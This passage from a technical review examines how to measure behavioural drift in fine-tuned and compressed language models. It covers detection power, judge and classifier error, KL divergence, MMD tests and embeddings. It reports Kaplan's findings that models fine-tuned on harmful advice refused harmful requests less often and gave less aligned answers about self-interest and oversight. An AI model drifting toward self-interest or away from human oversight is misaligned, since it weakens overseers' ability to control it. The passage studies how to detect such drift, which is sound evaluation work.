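The result of a drift check depends on the reference model. After fine-tuning on correct advice alone, Qwen with reasoning off refused harmful requests 31 points less often than the original model, and Llama 19 points less often. Kaplan compared the harmful versions with the correct-advice version to isolate the effect of the harmful content. An organisation deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model should also compare it with the original, because users will get the effects of the harmful content and of the fine-tuning itself.

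Averaging over different kinds of behaviour can also hide drift. In a preliminary run on seven kinds, Qwen's overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points after fully harmful training, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.4. Yet self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. If the other five kinds hadn't changed and all seven had equal weight, those two drops would have lowered the overall rate by only 4.9 points. Judging by the width of the interval, the run could reliably detect only overall changes of about 7.6 points or more, so two large drops became too small to detect once averaged. Those drops were probably somewhat exaggerated, because Kaplan chose them for their size, and on new questions the self-interest drift was 12 points.

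Kaplan also had a second judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rate replies from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned). Across eight comparisons of harmful with sound training data, the self-interest drifts ranked in the same order by rating as by the classifier's labels, except that the two largest swapped places. The drift at 75% harmful data with reasoning on did not show up in the ratings, where the average rating changed by only 0.02.

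Kaplan attributes this miss to a ceiling, because 97% of the baseline replies scored 7, the top of the scale. A ceiling would hide an improvement, or a slight decline among replies that all deserve a 7. But harmful drift lowers the ratings, and there was plenty of room below 7. The same judge's ratings fell by 0.60 at 100% harmful with reasoning on. A simpler explanation is that the replies at 75% were about as aligned as the baseline replies. In that case, a better scale would not have found the drift, but switching off the reasoning would have.

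The two scorers could also give opposite directions for a small change. When Kaplan compared Qwen's correct-advice version with the original, with reasoning off, the share of self-interest answers classified as aligned rose by 5 points, while the judge's average rating fell by 0.14. When Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, the 5-point gain shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

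### The smallest drift a test can detect

A result of "no drift" is informative only if the test could have found one. The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. If SE is the standard error of the measured change,

$$\text{minimum detectable drift}=(1.96+0.84)\times\text{SE}=2.8\times\text{SE}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. These are some of Kaplan's values, in percentage points:

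| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% against 0% harmful | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% against 0% harmful | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, correct advice against the original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

With reasoning on, a smaller drift is detectable with the same 30 questions because about 95% of Qwen's answers are aligned, so the percentage varies less by chance. With reasoning off, the 4.7-point drop at 25% harmful fits the trend in the other results but is not significant by itself.

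Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. To detect a 5-point change in Llama's self-interest, Kaplan would have needed up to 140 questions instead of 30. Detecting drift in rare behaviour takes far more data. For example, distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

The minimum detectable drift doesn't show how large a change could remain after a particular null result. For that, Kaplan used the interval from an equivalence test. At 75% harmful with reasoning on, the interval put the drift within 2.9 points of zero. But it doesn't account for the two versions running on different servers, which could shift the results by up to about 3 points.

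Kaplan then split the noise into its sources. When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance in the self-interest comparisons, while the models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. Kaplan concludes that adding questions increases precision more than using a better classifier does.

Scoring a reply twice can reveal random error, but not a mistake that the judge makes both times. On held-out medical questions, the classifier labelled only 77% of known harmful answers as harmful, and it labelled none of the correct answers as harmful. It found harmful advice in 54% of the answers from the fully harmful Qwen with reasoning off. If it missed the same share there, the true rate was $0.54/0.77\approx70\%$. Asking more questions would have made the 54% estimate more precise but no closer to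 70%.

### Compressed models: fidelity and quality

Providers also compress models, storing the weights with fewer bits so that the models are cheaper to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) tested compression on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 220 prompts from five subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer for quality from 1 to 7. For each prompt, Kaplan took the rating of the compressed model's answer and subtracted the average rating of two answers by the original model.

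With 4-bit weights instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the average change was +0.01 points for Qwen and −0.10 for Llama. Both 4-bit models were equivalent to the originals within 0.3 points, a margin Kaplan set in advance. The intervals for Chinese prose and difficult problems were too wide to establish equivalence in either model, although Kaplan claims it for every subject. With 3-bit weights, Qwen lost 0.70 points and Llama lost 1.84.

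Kaplan compared the 3-bit losses with *distribution fidelity*, a measure that takes less compute. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities. A fidelity of 1 means the probabilities are identical.

For Qwen, arithmetic word problems had the highest fidelity (0.95) and the smallest loss (0.09 points), but fidelity was misleading for the other four subjects. Of those, English prose had the smallest loss (0.46) despite a fidelity of only 0.84, while difficult mathematics and programming problems had the highest fidelity and the largest loss (1.11). Five subjects are few for comparing rankings, but fidelity also correlated only weakly with quality across the 220 individual answers, with a rank correlation of 0.19 for Qwen and 0.25 for Llama.

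Kaplan's explanation is that a different word in prose is usually as good as the original, while a different number in a proof is usually wrong. In an earlier experiment, replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for punctuation, even though the model was almost equally confident in both.

The evidence against two other measures that take little compute is weaker. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. In a pilot, an answer that had collapsed into repetition had a perplexity of 1.151, better than the 1.239 of the original model's answer, because repetition is easy to predict. Simple checks based on token agreement and length also passed 37% of the answers that the judge found unacceptable. Kaplan didn't compare either measure with the judge subject by subject.

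The study also suggests that a ceiling doesn't hide serious harm. The original Qwen scored 7 on every arithmetic problem, but its ratings dropped by 0.44 and 1.24 points under two versions of a cruder speed-up that skips 13 of its 28 layers.

A judge that rates the quality of each answer can miss a change in meaning. If compression replaced one recommendation with another that was equally sound, the rating could stay the same.

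### KL divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares the models' response distributions directly. If the old model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p(y\mid x)$ and the new one with probability $q(y\mid x)$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q\mid x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

The evaluator then averages this over the prompts. The average is 0 only if the distributions are equal. It usually changes if the two models swap roles, so it isn't a metric.

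KL divergence compares the probabilities of answers without accounting for what they mean. Suppose a model gives answer A to the tablets question half the time and the paraphrase B the other half, and fine-tuning changes this to 20% and 80%. The divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.2)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.8)\approx0.22$. Suppose instead that the model has one way of saying "continue" and one of saying "stop", and the share of "stop" rises from 5% to 10%. The divergence is 0.017, so the harmless change scores 13 times as high as the dangerous one. Grouping the answers by recommended action before computing the divergence reduces the harmless change's score to 0 and leaves the dangerous one's at 0.017.

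One way to estimate the sum is to draw answers from the old model and average the log ratio of the two probabilities. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, instead use a fixed set of $N$ prompts with answers. They list the log-probability that each model assigns to each answer and subtract the model's average. If the resulting lists are $\xi_p$ and $\xi_q$,

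$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\lVert\xi_p-\xi_q\rVert^2$$

This method needs no new answers, so it avoids the randomness of generation, but the evaluator needs access to the models' probabilities. The approximation also assumes that both models are close to the distribution that produced the fixed answers. Its rank correlation with the sampling estimate was 0.94 across pairs drawn from eight models and 0.83 across pairs drawn from 24. Among the 24, the correlation was 0.91 for pairs from the same family and 0.78 for other pairs. This is encouraging for drift checks because a fine-tuned model is usually closely related to the original.

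Oyama and colleagues also compared their estimate with an embedding distance and found a positive association. For each prompt, they drew ten answers from each of the eight models and averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of answers from different models. Unlike KL divergence, this average also includes the variation within each model. The eight models were also separate releases, most from different developers. The association therefore gives little evidence about whether the two measures would agree on a small change to one model.

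Two summaries of the same probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions. After a Llama-based model was trained further on data related to the Tulu 3 collection, the average log-probability of 10,000 Tulu 3 answers fell by 24.0, so by this measure the model had moved away from those answers. But seeing the prompt now raised the log-probability of its answer by 2.4 more than it had before the training, so by that measure the model had linked the answers slightly more closely to their prompts.

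### Tests that react to any change in the text

The test in *Model Equality Testing* needs only samples of text. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and compares answers position by position. Adding "Yes" to the start of answer A shifts every word, so none of its twelve words match, while changing "Keep" to "Stop" alters only one. The harmless addition therefore looks like a much larger change than the substitution.

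With 25 prompts and about ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It could also detect fine-tuning with a power above 50% after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia paragraphs to continue. An evaluator should therefore expect a significant result after fine-tuning, and that result doesn't show that the change matters. In 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models as different from the weights that Meta had released.

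On programming problems, differences in MMD, a text-based distance, explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences ($R^2=0.392$). Some pairs of models had a large MMD and nearly equal accuracy, often because both failed almost every problem. In one such pair, one model wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense such as "simulation" followed by a row of exclamation marks, a difference that showed up in MMD but not in accuracy.

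An evaluator can use the same test to look for a more meaningful change by replacing the kernel. *AgentProv* (2026), a later method for checking models that use software tools, first classifies which option the model chose in each response. Its kernel is 1 if two responses come from the same prompt template and contain the same choice, and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD depends only on how often the model chose each option. For one prompt, it is the sum of the squared differences between the two samples' shares for each option.

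For the tablets question, with the recommended action as the option, a switch from A to B scores 0. A rise in "stop" from 5% to 10%, with "continue" falling from 90% to 85%, scores $0.05^2+0.05^2=0.005$. The evaluator needs an equivalence test to show that such a change is acceptably small. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) discusses MMD in that setting.

### Large differences between models and small drift within one

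Qiao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that the choice of encoder need not matter. They ranked all 496 pairs of their 32 models by embedding distance. The rankings from three other encoders had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original. GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B were the two outliers under all four encoders. A ranking by Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which doesn't match answers by prompt, had a correlation of only 0.77 with the original, perhaps partly because it used far fewer prompts.

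The two outliers inflate these correlations, but not by much. They appear in 61 of the 496 pairs. If those pairs are the top 61 in both rankings, an overall correlation of 0.92 implies a correlation of about 0.88 among the other 435 pairs. For Gromov–Wasserstein, the same calculation lowers 0.77 to about 0.66.

The encoders therefore give largely similar results about which models are far apart, but their results may differ for a small drift within one model. Outputs from different models can differ in length, format and style on nearly every prompt, and most encoders will detect such differences. After fine-tuning, the change that matters might be a reversed recommendation in one answer out of 20, and many encoders detect that kind of change poorly.

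The distances from Qiao and colleagues also include sampling noise, which is a larger problem for small drifts. The closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, had a distance of 6.8, while GPT-2 was 88.5 from the other models on average. Noise of a few units would hardly change GPT-2's distance, but it could account for much of the 6.8. Checking whether it does would require a second run of the same model.

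### Embeddings and judges on the same changed model

The most useful evidence would be a study that scores the same fine-tuned models' answers with both an embedding distance and an LLM judge. A search found no such study, though several come close.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) changed a model's internal activations as it wrote, instead of fine-tuning it. The researchers measured the embedding similarity between the steered answers and answers from an aligned baseline. For dishonesty, this similarity peaked when they steered at layers 23 to 26 of Llama 3.3 70B, the same layers an LLM judge had rated best. For dismissiveness, the two measures also agreed, at around layer 29. The aligned baseline probably helped the embedding scores, because moving closer to it is an improvement. Distance from the old model, the usual measure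 of drift, doesn't show whether a change is an improvement.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) compared embedding cosine similarity with an LLM judge on pairs of solutions to 60 mathematics questions. The judge decided whether each pair used the same approach, and agreed with the cosine similarity ranking on 83.9% of the pairs. It called 22.8% of the high-similarity pairs different, but only 9.4% of the low-similarity pairs the same. Treating different solutions as similar was therefore the embedding's more common error, although the paper concludes that it is rare. In a drift check, this error would hide a real change.

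Goel and colleagues used both measures on fine-tuned models, but to score guesses about the training topic, not to measure how much the models' ordinary answers had changed.

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) used five judge set-ups to score the same 3,200 replies from trained models for undesirable traits. Its main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave scores 9.9 points below the median of the four judge models. The order of the trained models in the paper's main results held up under another judge, Llama 3.3 70B. A model could therefore pass a fixed limit, such as "no more than 20 points", under one judge and fail it under another, even if both judges rank the models in the same order.

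Kaplan's experiment would suit the missing comparison because Kaplan kept every reply and offers most of them to other researchers on request. Someone could compute the embedding distance between the original model and the correct-advice version, and then between the correct-advice version and each harmful one. If the first distance were as large as the others, the embeddings would mainly be detecting that training had taken place. The replies from the 75% harmful version with reasoning on would also show whether an embedding detects a change that both of Kaplan's scorers missed.
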